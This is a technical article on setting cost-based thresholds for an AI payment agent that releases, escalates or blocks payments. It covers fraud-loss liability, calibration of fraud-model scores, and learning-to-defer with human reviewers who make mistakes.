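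Complaints are easier to count, but the counts can mislead. For every 100 reimbursement claims, most firms in Frontier's sample had one or two complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Four firms had between 4 and 13. These complaints come from people who say they were defrauded, so their cost belongs in L. The ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delayed payments, which could mean that delays do little harm or that annoyed customers leave without complaining. The harm from a delay also depends on the payment. One firm told Frontier it was particularly worried about stopping a business from paying its staff.

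### Measuring the costs

The most direct way to estimate c is to time reviews. If review times vary as much as Zeimarani and colleagues assumed, timing about 250 reviews would give the mean to within 0.6 minutes, or 36 cents, with 95% confidence. Software logs are cheaper than an observer, but they may include a coffee break in the review time and leave out a phone call made after the clerk closed the case. An observer avoids both problems but may cause the clerk to work differently. Moving the threshold changes what happens to borderline cases, so the company should time those instead of using the average for all cases.

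To estimate the cost of friction, a company can hold some payments at random, release others with similar scores, and compare how many customers in each group complain, cancel or leave. Comparing all customers whose payments were held with everyone else would not isolate this cost, because customers who make unusual payments may be more likely to leave anyway.

Such experiments can need many customers. Suppose 5% of customers normally leave within a year, and a hold raises this to 6%. The company would need about 8,200 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each customer is worth €300, the effect adds €3 to the cost of a hold. The experiment also inconveniences honest customers, and the law may limit it, since UK firms can use the extra three days only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. It measures only the cost of a delay, which is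 part of c. A refusal may upset customers much more, but refusing honest payments at random to measure this is hard to justify.

A company can also infer costs from past decisions. If a finance manager has been sending invoices with a 1% error probability to a clerk only when they exceed €600, the manager is acting as if a review costs €6. This requires no new data, but it assumes that the manager knew the error probability. If the manager thought it was 2%, the implied cost is €12. The method also copies old mistakes into the new rule. For example, the 18-to-1 cost ratio implied by Alves and colleagues' limit on false alarms is unreliable if that limit was poorly chosen.

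### How much a wrong estimate matters

Suppose the company uses the average review cost of €12 when one more review costs only €6. The lower threshold doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%, so the agent releases a €2,000 payment with an error probability of 0.45%. The expected cost is €9, which is €3 more than a review. The upper threshold falls from 90% to 80%, so the agent blocks a payment that is 85% likely to be bad. Blocking it also has an expected cost of €9, again €3 more than a review.

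The table shows the effect of getting one cost wrong at a time. The true costs are still L = €2,000, B = €60 and c = €6.

| Estimate used | Release below | Block above | Example of a mistake | Expected cost | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = €12 | 0.6% | 80% | releases at q = 0.45% | €9 | €6 |
| c = €3 | 0.15% | 95% | reviews at q = 0.2% | €6 | €4 |
| L = €1,000 | 0.6% | 90% | releases at q = 0.45% | €9 | €6 |
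| L = €8,000 | 0.075% | 90% | reviews at q = 0.1% | €6 | €2 |
| B = €20 | 0.3% | 70% | blocks at q = 80% | €12 | €6 |
| B = €300 | 0.3% | 98% | reviews at q = 95% | €6 | €3 |

Halving L has the same effect on the lower threshold as doubling c, because that threshold depends only on their ratio. B affects only the upper threshold as long as there is a review band. Few invoices are likely to have an error probability between 70% and 98%, so a rough estimate of B is usually good enough for an accounts department. B matters much more if no reviewer is available, because it then also affects which payments the agent releases.

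A mistake in c has a limited effect on each payment. If the company's estimate is €6 too high, any one decision costs at most €6 extra, and only payments just below the mistaken threshold cost that much. The total extra cost depends on how many payments lie between the true threshold and the one the company uses. Since most payments have a low error probability, there may be more of them between 0.15% and 0.3% than between 0.3% and 0.6%. In that case, underestimating c could cost more in total than overestimating it, even though the extra cost per payment is smaller.

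This also helps decide how much to spend on measurement. Suppose the company is confident that c is between €4 and €9, which puts the lower threshold for a €2,000 payment between 0.2% and 0.45%. If it uses €6, it loses at most €3 on each payment in that range. With 200 such payments a year, knowing c exactly would save no more than €600 a year at the lower threshold, so a large timing study would not be worth paying for.

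### Who bears each cost

A firm that counts only its own costs will choose a different threshold from one that counts everyone's. Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to credit-transfer fraud across the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). A bank that bears the other 15% of a €2,000 loss has an L of €300. If it pays the full €6 for a review, its lower threshold is 2% instead of 0.3%, and it has no financial reason to review payments between the two. The split varies more for cards, with customers bearing more than half of the losses in some countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

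The UK's 50:50 split leaves a smaller gap. The sending bank's L on a £2,000 scam is £1,000, so with a £6 review its threshold is 0.6%, twice what it would be if the bank counted the whole loss. A bank that used to reimburse victims in full therefore has a weaker incentive to review payments than before. But receiving banks, which generally paid nothing under the earlier voluntary code, now have a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. Because reimbursement is capped, each bank owes at most £42,500 on a £200,000 scam, and the customer loses £115,000 unless a bank chooses to pay more.

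Some evidence suggests that liability changes what banks do. Frontier estimates that losses to push-payment fraud have fallen by £73 million a year. UK Finance disputes this picture because its own data shows such fraud rising by 19% in 2025, though the two figures count fraud differently. UK Finance also argues that only banks reimburse victims, although most scams start online or through telecoms companies. For online and telecoms companies, the L of a scam payment is close to zero.

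Making banks pay for fraud can also lead them to block too many payments, because customers bear most of the cost of a wrong block. If a bank counts only €10 of the €60 cost of a wrong block, its upper threshold falls from 90% to 40%. It would then block a payment with a 50% chance of being fraudulent, because the block has an expected cost to the bank of €5 and a review costs €6. The total expected cost of the block, including the customer's share, is €30. Frontier found that some UK firms had frozen more payments or restricted transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, but little evidence that firms were widely withdrawing services from riskier customers.

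A regulator should count everyone's costs, not only the bank's. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) treats reimbursement as a transfer from payment firms to their customers, and concentrates on what the policy costs in fraud prevention and extra friction. A bank can similarly check whether its rule harms its customers by calculating the thresholds once with its own costs and once with everyone's. Where the two sets of thresholds lead to different decisions on a payment, the bank is saving money at someone else's expense.

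In the US, customers who use agents may bear most of the loss. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the law presumes that a bank transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer wanted. This makes consumer law less likely to override the terms that US banks introduced in November. A business is generally bound by a payment if its bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith. With credit cards, the merchant often pays when a customer successfully disputes a purchase. The law does not settle how the customer and the agent's provider should divide a loss when the agent exceeds its instructions, and a provider that expects to pay nothing has little reason to make its agent stop and ask.

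The same problem can arise inside one company. If the accounts team must keep staffing costs down but stolen payments come out of a central budget, the team will want to set the lower threshold high. If the team is blamed for every fraud but suppliers bear the delays, it will send too many invoices to review. The finance department should therefore set c, L and B for the whole company, rather than leave them to the team that runs the agent.

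## Turning a model's score into a probability

The agent compares thresholds set by L, B and c with an error probability, q, which has to come from a model. A fraud model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, but that score may not be a probability. The confidence that a language model states in words may not be one either.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Developers often judge fraud models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad payment scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score leaves the order unchanged but turns a score of 2% into 0.04%. The estimated loss from paying a €2,000 invoice then falls from €40 to €0.80, so the agent pays an invoice it should have escalated.

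*Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026) shows how far a model's score can differ from the probability of fraud. Its best model, tested on simulated payments, had an AUC of 0.91. At the chosen cutoff score of 0.96, the model flagged 719 payments, of which 527 were fraudulent. If the scores had been probabilities, at least 96% of those payments should have been fraudulent, but only 73% were.

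A company that uses one fixed cutoff only needs the model to rank transactions. But a payment agent's thresholds vary with the transaction amount, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that a model calibrated only at one cutoff may be very unreliable at other scores. Calibrated scores also let a company recompute its thresholds when a cost changes, without modifying the model.

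### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram compares scores with outcomes. To draw one, a company groups past payments by score, leaving out any that the model trained on. It then plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of the group that turned out to be bad on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the group's scores are too low, and a point below it means they are too high. Blocked payments complicate this because nobody learns whether they were bad.

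The table gives made-up results for 100,000 invoices of €2,000 each.

| Score | Invoices | Average score | Bad invoices predicted | Bad invoices found | Share found bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 60,000 | 0.05% | 30 | 48 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 30,000 | 0.2% | 60 | 120 | 0.4% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 8,000 | 0.6% | 48 | 56 | 0.7% |
| 1% to 10% | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 34 | 1.7% |

The error in the second row costs the most. The agent releases these invoices because they score below the 0.3% threshold, but their expected loss is €8 each, €2 more than the cost of a review. Over 30,000 invoices, the difference comes to €60,000. The error in the last row is larger, but it doesn't change the decision at this payment size because 1.7% and 6% are both inside the review band.

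On a diagram whose axes run from 0 to 100%, all four points would sit in the bottom left corner and appear to be on the diagonal. Logarithmic axes space 0.1%, 1% and 10% evenly, which makes the errors visible.

The usual summary of such a diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |share found bad in group m − average score in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of payments in group m and n is the total. A common version uses ten groups of equal width, so the first group covers every score from 0 to 10%. All 100,000 invoices fall into it. Their average score is 0.258%, and 0.258% of them were bad, so the ECE is zero. Even with the four groups in the table, it is only 0.0017. This matters in practice because the 5.1% cutoff for bank-account applications, which *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) also used, falls in the middle of that first group.

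A model can also get a low ECE while giving every payment the same score. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and always answers "cat" with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 models, and the one that always predicted the average rate scored best on a similar measure. ECE also tends to fall as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

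A live system at the Singapore bank OCBC shows that an average can reveal little about low scores. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. Over four weeks, its ECE was 0.079 overall and 0.021 for scores above 0.8, where the bank raises alerts. The groups below 0.8 held no more than eight cases with known outcomes, so Zhang and colleagues did not interpret them. That is reasonable for a bank that acts only on high scores, but an agent with a threshold of 0.3% would need evidence about low scores, where the diagram is nearly empty.

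A company has to check many payments to estimate how often those scored near the review threshold are bad. If it checks 1,000 payments with similar scores and finds three bad ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.06% to 0.9%. If it checks 10,000 and finds 30, the range narrows to between 0.2% and 0.43%, which still includes the threshold.

Two other measures, the Brier score and log-loss, reflect both ranking and calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counting a bad payment as 1 and a good one as 0. Log-loss is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual outcome). Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, prefer the Brier score because a single confident mistake can make log-loss infinite. But the Brier score barely changes when low probabilities are wrong. Scoring payments at 0.2% when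 their true risk is 0.4% raises it by about 0.1% and log-loss by about 3%, so log-loss is more useful here.

Even a perfect diagram describes only averages, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out. Of the invoices that score 2%, half may come from familiar accounts with a risk of 0.1% and half from new accounts with a risk of 3.9%. The agent would then send all of them to a reviewer, when it should release half. A company can look for such mixtures by drawing separate diagrams for new and familiar accounts. It should also separate small and large payments, because the threshold depends on the amount.

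### Correcting for undersampling

The way developers prepare training data is a common cause of inflated scores. When only two payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, a model can be 99.8% accurate by calling every payment legitimate. Developers therefore often undersample, keeping all the fraudulent payments and discarding most of the legitimate ones. The model then learns from data in which fraud is more common than it is among real payments.

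*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) trained several models on equal numbers of legitimate and fraudulent transactions. On test data with the same balance, at least 88% of the transactions each model flagged were fraudulent. On data with the real proportion of fraud, the share fell to 5% for logistic regression and 8% for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

If the developers discarded good payments at random, a formula reverses the effect. Let s be the model's score and β the share of good payments kept in training. Discarding good payments multiplies the odds that a payment is bad by 1/β, so the true odds are β times the odds implied by the score:

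p/(1 − p) = β × s/(1 − s)

which rearranges to

p = βs/(βs − s + 1)

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, credit this version to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015). With β = 0.01 and a score of 20%, p is 0.002/0.802, or about 0.25%. The score is well above the 0.3% threshold, but p is just below it, so the agent should release the €2,000 invoice.

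| Score (s) | Probability (p) when β = 0.01 | Expected loss from releasing €2,000 | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | €0.20 | release |
| 20% | 0.25% | €5 | release |
| 50% | 0.99% | €20 | escalate |
| 90% | 8.3% | €165 | escalate |
| 99.95% | 95% | €1,905 | block |

For this model, the review band of 0.3% to 90% corresponds to scores between about 23% and 99.9%.

The formula assumes that the model is right about the data it trained on, and it magnifies small errors in high scores. Phelps and colleagues trained two random forests on the same simulated data, keeping 3% of the common class. The forests' highest scores were 0.984 and 0.952, which the formula turned into probabilities of 65% and 37%. The researchers also used records of wildfires, which are even rarer than fraud, and varied the forest's settings and the share of data kept. The highest predicted number of fires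 was over 40% above the lowest. The researchers advise against using the formula with tree-based models, which are common in fraud detection, and recommend learning the correction from data.

The formula also fails after SMOTE, a method that creates extra examples of the rare class by blending real ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that models trained with SMOTE still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.09 after the formula was applied, while a correction learned from data reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes the failure to SMOTE changing what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are.

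Accuracy measures may not reveal any of this. Across Liu's five datasets, undersampling raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, while the F1 score improved slightly and AUC barely changed. On one of the datasets, which covers 1,000 German loans, the ECE was 0.093 with the original data, 0.181 with undersampling, and 0.026 with SMOTE followed by a learned correction. Researchers seldom check for this damage. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

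### Learning the correction from past payments

Recalibration fits a function that turns scores into probabilities, using past payments that the model did not train on. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that if the function always rises with the score, the ranking stays unchanged. Recalibration can therefore correct the probabilities, but it can't make the model better at telling fraudulent invoices from honest ones.

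**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a slope and a shift. It works well with little data if the true relationship has roughly that shape. Some software uses the score itself, s, as the input, but Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that this version can't correct a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. Using the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), solves the problem, because undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant.

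Low scores show why it is better to fit the calibration curve to the log-odds of the scores than to the raw scores. Suppose a model's scores are already correct, so that a payment scored at 1% is ten times as risky as one scored at 0.1%. These scores differ by only 0.009, so a curve fitted to the raw scores would need a slope of about 256 to keep the tenfold difference. It would then treat a payment scored at 10% as almost certainly bad. On the log-odds scale, a slope of 1 and no shift leave every score unchanged.

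**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. It needs the least data, but it assumes that the model is merely too confident or not confident enough. It leaves a score of 50% unchanged at any temperature, so it cannot correct for undersampling with β = 0.01, after which a score of 50% should become about 1%. It can also make calibration worse for the rare class. *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* (2023) found this in a test on a network of research collaborations, where calibration improved only for the common class.

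**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It fits a step function by merging neighbouring groups of payments until the share of bad ones rises from each step to the next. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives 200 cases as the minimum for this method. That is far too few for payments, because 200 payments with a fraud rate of 0.2% would usually include no fraud.

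Isotonic regression can underestimate risk on its lowest step. If the 10,000 lowest-scoring payments were all good, it gives new payments with similar scores exactly zero probability of being bad, and the agent will release them whatever the amount. But finding no bad payments among 10,000 is consistent with a true risk of up to 0.03%, which is enough to justify reviewing a €20,000 payment.

**Venn-Abers** calibration reduces this problem by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new payment. One fit adds the payment to the past data as a good payment and gives a probability p₀. The other adds it as a bad payment and gives p₁. The usual way to combine them is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For a payment that scores below all 10,000 good ones, p₀ is zero and p₁ is about 0.01%, so the combined probability is about 0.01% instead of zero. A wide gap between p₀ and p₁ suggests that the company has too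 little data at that score. The method's guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but only if new payments resemble past ones, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

### How much data, and which method

The number of bad payments limits all these methods more than the total number of payments does. A company needs about 100 bad payments to estimate the overall fraud rate to within 20%. If 0.2% of payments are bad, that means checking about 50,000 payments. Estimating each step of a five-step staircase that precisely would take about 250,000 payments. Few accounts departments see 100 frauds, so most may have to rely on a bank or software provider that can pool data from many customers.

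Two large comparisons tested the methods on general datasets. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Venn-Abers reduced log-loss by 14.2% on average. Beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, reduced it by 13.7%, and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression increased it slightly. Platt scaling helped in only about half the cases. Recalibration often made several of the strongest models worse, including CatBoost, a popular system based on decision trees. This may be partly because setting data aside for recalibration leaves less for training.

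Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked the methods by how often each beat the others on the Brier score. For two-class problems, the best were beta calibration, Platt scaling on log-odds and a similar method called quadratic scaling. Platt scaling on raw scores and methods that sort scores into groups both made conventional models for tabular data worse on average. Venn-Abers barely improved on the original scores for tabular data, although it had led Manokhin and Grønhaug's ranking. The difference may come from the measures, since a few very badly calibrated models can dominate an average reduction in log-loss but each counts only once in a tally of wins. Consistent with this, *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes that Venn-Abers helps models that rank well but are poorly calibrated, and may harm those already well calibrated.

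For a payment agent, beta calibration or Platt scaling on log-odds is the better starting point, because both give smooth curves and need fewer fraud cases than a staircase. Neither comparison measured accuracy for probabilities around 0.3%, so the company should check the result in that range with a table like the one above. If the original scores already pass that check, it should keep them unchanged.

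The check should use payments from a later period than those used to fit the correction. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026) did this in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, using a random forest trained to detect illicit transactions. Of the labelled transactions, 8.6% were illicit in the recalibration period, but only 4.6% were in the later test period. The recalibrated probabilities were still more reliable than the original scores. However, a correction fitted to the earlier rate can overstate the risk when fraud becomes rarer, so it needs refitting as fraud changes.

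### Counting the costs twice

Some developers build costs into training by giving the model a larger penalty for missing a fraud than for raising a false alarm. This inflates the scores just as undersampling does. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive the effect for any set of weights. With a weight of w on bad payments and 1 on good ones, a model that has learned the true probability q will give a score of

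wq/(wq + 1 − q)

In the running example, a developer might set w to L/B, or about 33. A payment with a true risk of 0.1% then scores 3.2%. If the agent treats this score as a probability and compares it with the 0.3% threshold, it counts the cost of fraud twice and escalates a payment whose expected loss is only €2.

The mistake sets both ends of the review band too low. The agent starts escalating at a true risk of about 0.009%, where it spends €6 on a review to avoid an expected loss of 18 cents. It starts blocking at a true risk of about 21%, where blocking has an expected cost of €47 and a review would cost €6.

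Weighted training gives consistent decisions if the costs aren't applied again when the agent decides. For an agent that can only release or block, blocking when the weighted score exceeds 50% is equivalent to using the earlier threshold of B/(L + B), or 2.9%, on the unweighted probability. Alves and colleagues also apply the costs only once in their system for dividing fraud cases between a model and a team of analysts. They weight the training examples by cost, then choose the assignments with the highest estimated chance of a correct decision.

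Some evidence suggests that applying the costs after training works better than training on them. Autor and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as serious as a false alarm. Training without weights and adjusting the predictions afterwards gave a weighted loss about 7% lower than training with the weights, averaged over five runs. They attribute this to heavy weights pushing most predictions towards "pneumonia", so that the model gains less from learning to tell the cases apart. The resulting diagnoses improved less consistently, and for two of the other lung and heart conditions they were no better on average. The result may not carry over to payments, since the model that saved the most money in Höppner and colleagues' tests on bank transfers was trained on the costs.

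The formula is also only a guide to what weights do in practice. In Liu's tests, weighting the classes equally raised the average ECE of tree-based models only from 0.052 to 0.058, so using the formula to reverse the weights' effect could have done more harm than the weights did. A company that buys its model may not know whether the supplier used weights, but it can add up the scores of last month's payments and compare the total with the number that proved bad. If the scores add up to 900 and only 60 payments were bad, the company should not compare them with a cost threshold until it has recalibrated them. Matching totals don't prove that a model is well calibrated, because the scores for the 100,000 invoices in the table would pass this test, with 258 bad invoices predicted and 258 found.

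## Learning to defer: allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

The thresholds so far assume that the reviewer is always right. But a clerk who checks the €2,000 invoice with the new bank account sees much the same documents as the agent, so an invoice that is hard for the model may be hard for the clerk too. Learning to defer takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. Leitão and colleagues explain that it may then be better to send the clerk slightly easier cases on which the clerk would do better than the model.

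### The review band with a fallible reviewer

Suppose the reviewer approves a bad payment with probability m and refuses a good one with probability f. The expected cost of escalating is then

c + qmL + (1 − q)fB

Releasing still costs qL and blocking still costs (1 − q)B. Escalating is cheaper than releasing when

q > (c + fB) / ((1 − m)L + fB)

and cheaper than blocking when

q < ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + mL)

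If m and f are both zero, these are the old thresholds, c/L and 1 − c/B.

A company could look for plausible values of m and f in Zeimarani and colleagues' simulation of fraud on Pix. The simulated analysts refuse 85% of fraudulent payments when a thief has taken over the account, 60% when someone has swapped a QR code, and 55% when a fraudster has talked the victim into paying. The rates differ because a stolen account leaves traces on the device used, while the victim of a scam personally authorises the payment. The analysts also refuse 3% of legitimate payments. All these rates are assumptions, because the researchers had no data to calibrate them.

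If the clerk misses 40% of bad payments (m) and refuses 3% of good ones (f), the range of error probabilities at which a €2,000 payment is worth escalating shrinks from 0.3%–90% to about 0.65%–6.1%. The invoice with a 2% error probability is still within that range. Escalating it now has an expected cost of €23.76, with €6 for the review, €16 for bad payments the clerk misses and €1.76 for good ones the clerk refuses. This is less than the €40 expected loss from paying without review, but the saving is about €16, compared with €34 if the clerk made no mistakes.

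| Bad payments missed (m) | Good payments refused (f) | Release below | Block above | Most a review can save, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 90% | €58.25 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.41% | 33% | €53.59 |
| 15% | 3% | 0.46% | 14.6% | €47.77 |
| 40% | 3% | 0.65% | 6.1% | €33.20 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.78% | 4.9% | €27.38 |

Allowing for the clerk's mistakes moves the upper threshold much further than the lower one. Blocking a suspicious payment risks only €60, while sending it to a clerk risks €2,000 if it is bad and the clerk lets it through. For an invoice with a 20% error probability, blocking has an expected cost of €48, while review by a clerk who misses 40% of bad payments costs about €167. An agent that still used the old band would waste €119 on this invoice. At the lower end, using the old band wastes only €2.39 on an invoice with a 0.45% error probability, which costs €11.39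 to escalate and €9 to release.

The last column of the table has a simple formula. A review of a given payment can save at most

(1 − m − f) × LB/(L + B)

before its own cost, and if c is higher than this, there is no review band. The factor 1 − m − f is the share of bad payments the reviewer refuses minus the share of good ones. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer. It is zero for someone who refuses 30% of all payments at random, and nobody should pay for that opinion.

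The clerk's mistakes change two conclusions from earlier sections. With a perfect reviewer, a rough estimate of B was good enough, because B affected only the upper threshold and few invoices came near it. With the fallible clerk, raising B from €20 to €300 moves that threshold from 1.6% to 26%, a range that may include many invoices with new bank accounts. The second change concerns large payments. For a €20,000 payment with B at €60, the band runs from 0.065% to 0.65%, so the agent should refuse a payment that is 99% likely to be good. That may be right if refusal only means that the supplier calls and sorts it out. If refusing a large payment does more damage than that, €60 is too low. Either way, this is a reason to give large payments a better check than a €6 glance.

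### Equal doubt, different reviewers' errors

Using a single m for all payments hides the most important differences between them. Suppose two invoices each have a 2% error probability, so a rule based only on q must treat them alike. One is from a domestic supplier, and the clerk can check the name on the account, so m is 10%. The other is from abroad, the clerk cannot check the name, and m is 90%. With f at 3%, escalating the domestic invoice costs €11.76 and escalating the foreign one costs €43.76. The agent should escalate the domestic invoice and, if this clerk is the only help available, release the foreign one at an expected loss of €40.

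The miss rate may also depend on the score. Fraudulent payments that the model scores low are often well disguised, and the disguise may fool the clerk too. The lower threshold should therefore be based on the clerk's miss rate for low-scoring fraud, which is probably higher than the clerk's average. A clerk helps most by finding information the model doesn't have, for instance by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

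Most research on learning to defer tries to minimize the number of mistakes rather than the money lost, and for payments this can reverse the decision. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to let the model or the reviewer decide, whichever is more likely to be right. For the invoice with a 2% chance of being bad, the model would be right to pay 98% of the time. A clerk who misses 40% of bad payments and refuses 3% of good ones would be right 96.3% of the time. The rule therefore leaves the decision to the model, which pays at an expected loss of €40, even though asking the less accurate clerk has an expected cost of only €23.76.

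### Training the hand-over rule

Madras and colleagues' original method trains two neural networks together. One classifies the case and the other decides whether to pass it on. For each training case, Leitão and colleagues give the loss as

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (reviewer's error + γ)

Here s is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 if not, the reviewer's error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and γ is a fixed penalty for asking the reviewer. Training uses the second network's output as the probability that s is 1 and adjusts both networks to lower the expected loss. The classifier's mistakes on cases that go to the reviewer don't add to the loss, so training can focus on its accuracy on the rest.

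Networks learn by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A count of the system's mistakes doesn't provide that direction, because a small adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. For example, moving a cutoff from 0.65% to 0.66% usually changes no decision in the training data. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count.

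The settings with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest mistakes. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. According to Alves and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that Madras and colleagues' loss is not consistent and proposed one that is. Their method treats "ask the reviewer" as one more possible answer. For each payment, the network divides 100% among "good", "bad" and "ask". The loss rewards the share given to the correct label and, if the reviewer was right about that payment, the share given to "ask".

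Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that the probabilities this produces can imply an impossible accuracy for the reviewer. If the reviewer has a probability a of being right, the ideal share for "ask" is a/(1 + a), so a company can recover a by dividing the share for "ask" by the sum of the other two. A reviewer who is right 96% of the time should get a share of 49%. But an imperfectly trained network can give "ask" 60%, and 60 divided by 40 implies that the reviewer is right 150% of the time. The network's choices between asking and answering may still be sensible, but a rule that weighs the reviewer's mistakes in euros cannot use such a number. Verma and Nalisnick instead fit a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the reviewer is right, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1.

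Consistency in this sense is a weak guarantee because it assumes that training can choose any function, whereas real models come from a limited family, such as networks of a certain size. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) therefore study two further guarantees. Realizable consistency means that if some member of the family makes no mistakes, minimising the surrogate will find one that makes none. A consistency bound uses the gap between the surrogate loss and its minimum to limit the gap between the true loss and the best the family can achieve, so it is informative even before training reaches the minimum. Neither guarantee implies the other. The bound is more useful for payments, because honest and fraudulent invoices can look identical, so no rule will be free of mistakes.

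### One stage or two

Joint training makes the system depend on its reviewers. Leitão and colleagues point out that a classifier that has learned to neglect the hard cases cannot handle them when the analysts are away. Its scores on those cases are also useless to fraud analysts, who commonly look at the score when they decide.

The alternative is two-stage training, which fits the classifier on all cases, freezes it, and then fits the hand-over rule. Mao regards this as the crucial setting for many applications. Mao and colleagues give surrogate losses for it that have all three guarantees when there are two decision-makers, counting the frozen model as one, so the guarantees cover an agent with a single reviewer. With more reviewers, the guarantees need extra assumptions.

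A test on medical images is less encouraging. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) evaluates the standard two-stage method on scans labelled by human experts, which its authors believe is a first. Most earlier tests of such methods used simulated experts. The standard method performed worse than the authors' own version, in which the model may also advise the person who receives a case. The gap was widest on the dataset with real experts' readings.

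For a payment agent, a two-stage approach fits well with the rest of the method because the company already has a calibrated q. It can fit one model for the chance that a clerk approves a bad payment of a given kind and another for the chance that the clerk refuses a good one, then put q and these two probabilities into the formulas for the band.

Data is a harder problem, because the methods described so far need the reviewer's opinion on every training case, including the thousands that the model decides alone. Mozannar and Sontag suggested using a model of the reviewer to predict the missing opinions, but Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the reviewed cases differ from the rest. In fraud detection they always differ, because analysts see the cases where the model had low confidence.

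### Choosing among several reviewers

With several reviewers, the agent calculates the expected cost of passing the transaction to each one and of deciding alone, then picks the option with the lowest. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant that reviews purchases in two tiers. An analyst can accept or reject a purchase, or pass it to a senior colleague who may research it further or contact the customer. The senior check is much more likely to be right but takes far longer.

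Suppose the supplier-payment agent can choose between the €6 glance, with m at 40% and f at 3%, and a €25 phone call to the supplier, with m at 5% and f at 1%. For a €2,000 invoice, the cheapest choices are:

- release below 0.65%
- glance from 0.65% to about 2.5%
- phone call from about 2.5% to 21.6%
- block above 21.6%

The agent sends the invoice with a 2% chance of fraud to the clerk for a quick look. The phone call is worth making only when fraud is more likely. It lets the agent keep checking invoices with a fraud risk of 6.1% or more that it would otherwise have to refuse.

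Learning such a rule from data gets harder as the number of reviewers grows. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the design that puts the labels and all the reviewers into one list of competing answers. In the simplest version, the loss rewards the network once for the correct label and once more for each reviewer who was right. If six of eight reviewers are right about a case, that case has seven times the influence on the network that it would have in ordinary training. Such cases are mostly easy, so training concentrates on them instead of on the close calls between deciding and asking a reviewer.

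One proposed repair rewards only the highest-scoring of the reviewers who were right. This lowers the scores of the others who were right, so a small early lead can become permanent. The method may then stop considering a specialist who is the only person able to spot a rare fraud. In a simulation built to test for this, the repaired method never chose the specialist on cases where others were also right, while Montreuil and colleagues' own method did so 99.4% of the time.

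Their method replaces the single list with separate estimates. One part of the network estimates the label, and a yes-or-no estimate for each reviewer gives the chance that this person is right. They prove a bound on the true loss that does not get worse as the team grows, provided each reviewer keeps the same weight in training. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, the system's accuracy stayed at about 92% as the number of experts rose from 8 to 32. An earlier method's accuracy fell from 86% to 78%, below the 91% that the classifier reached with no experts.

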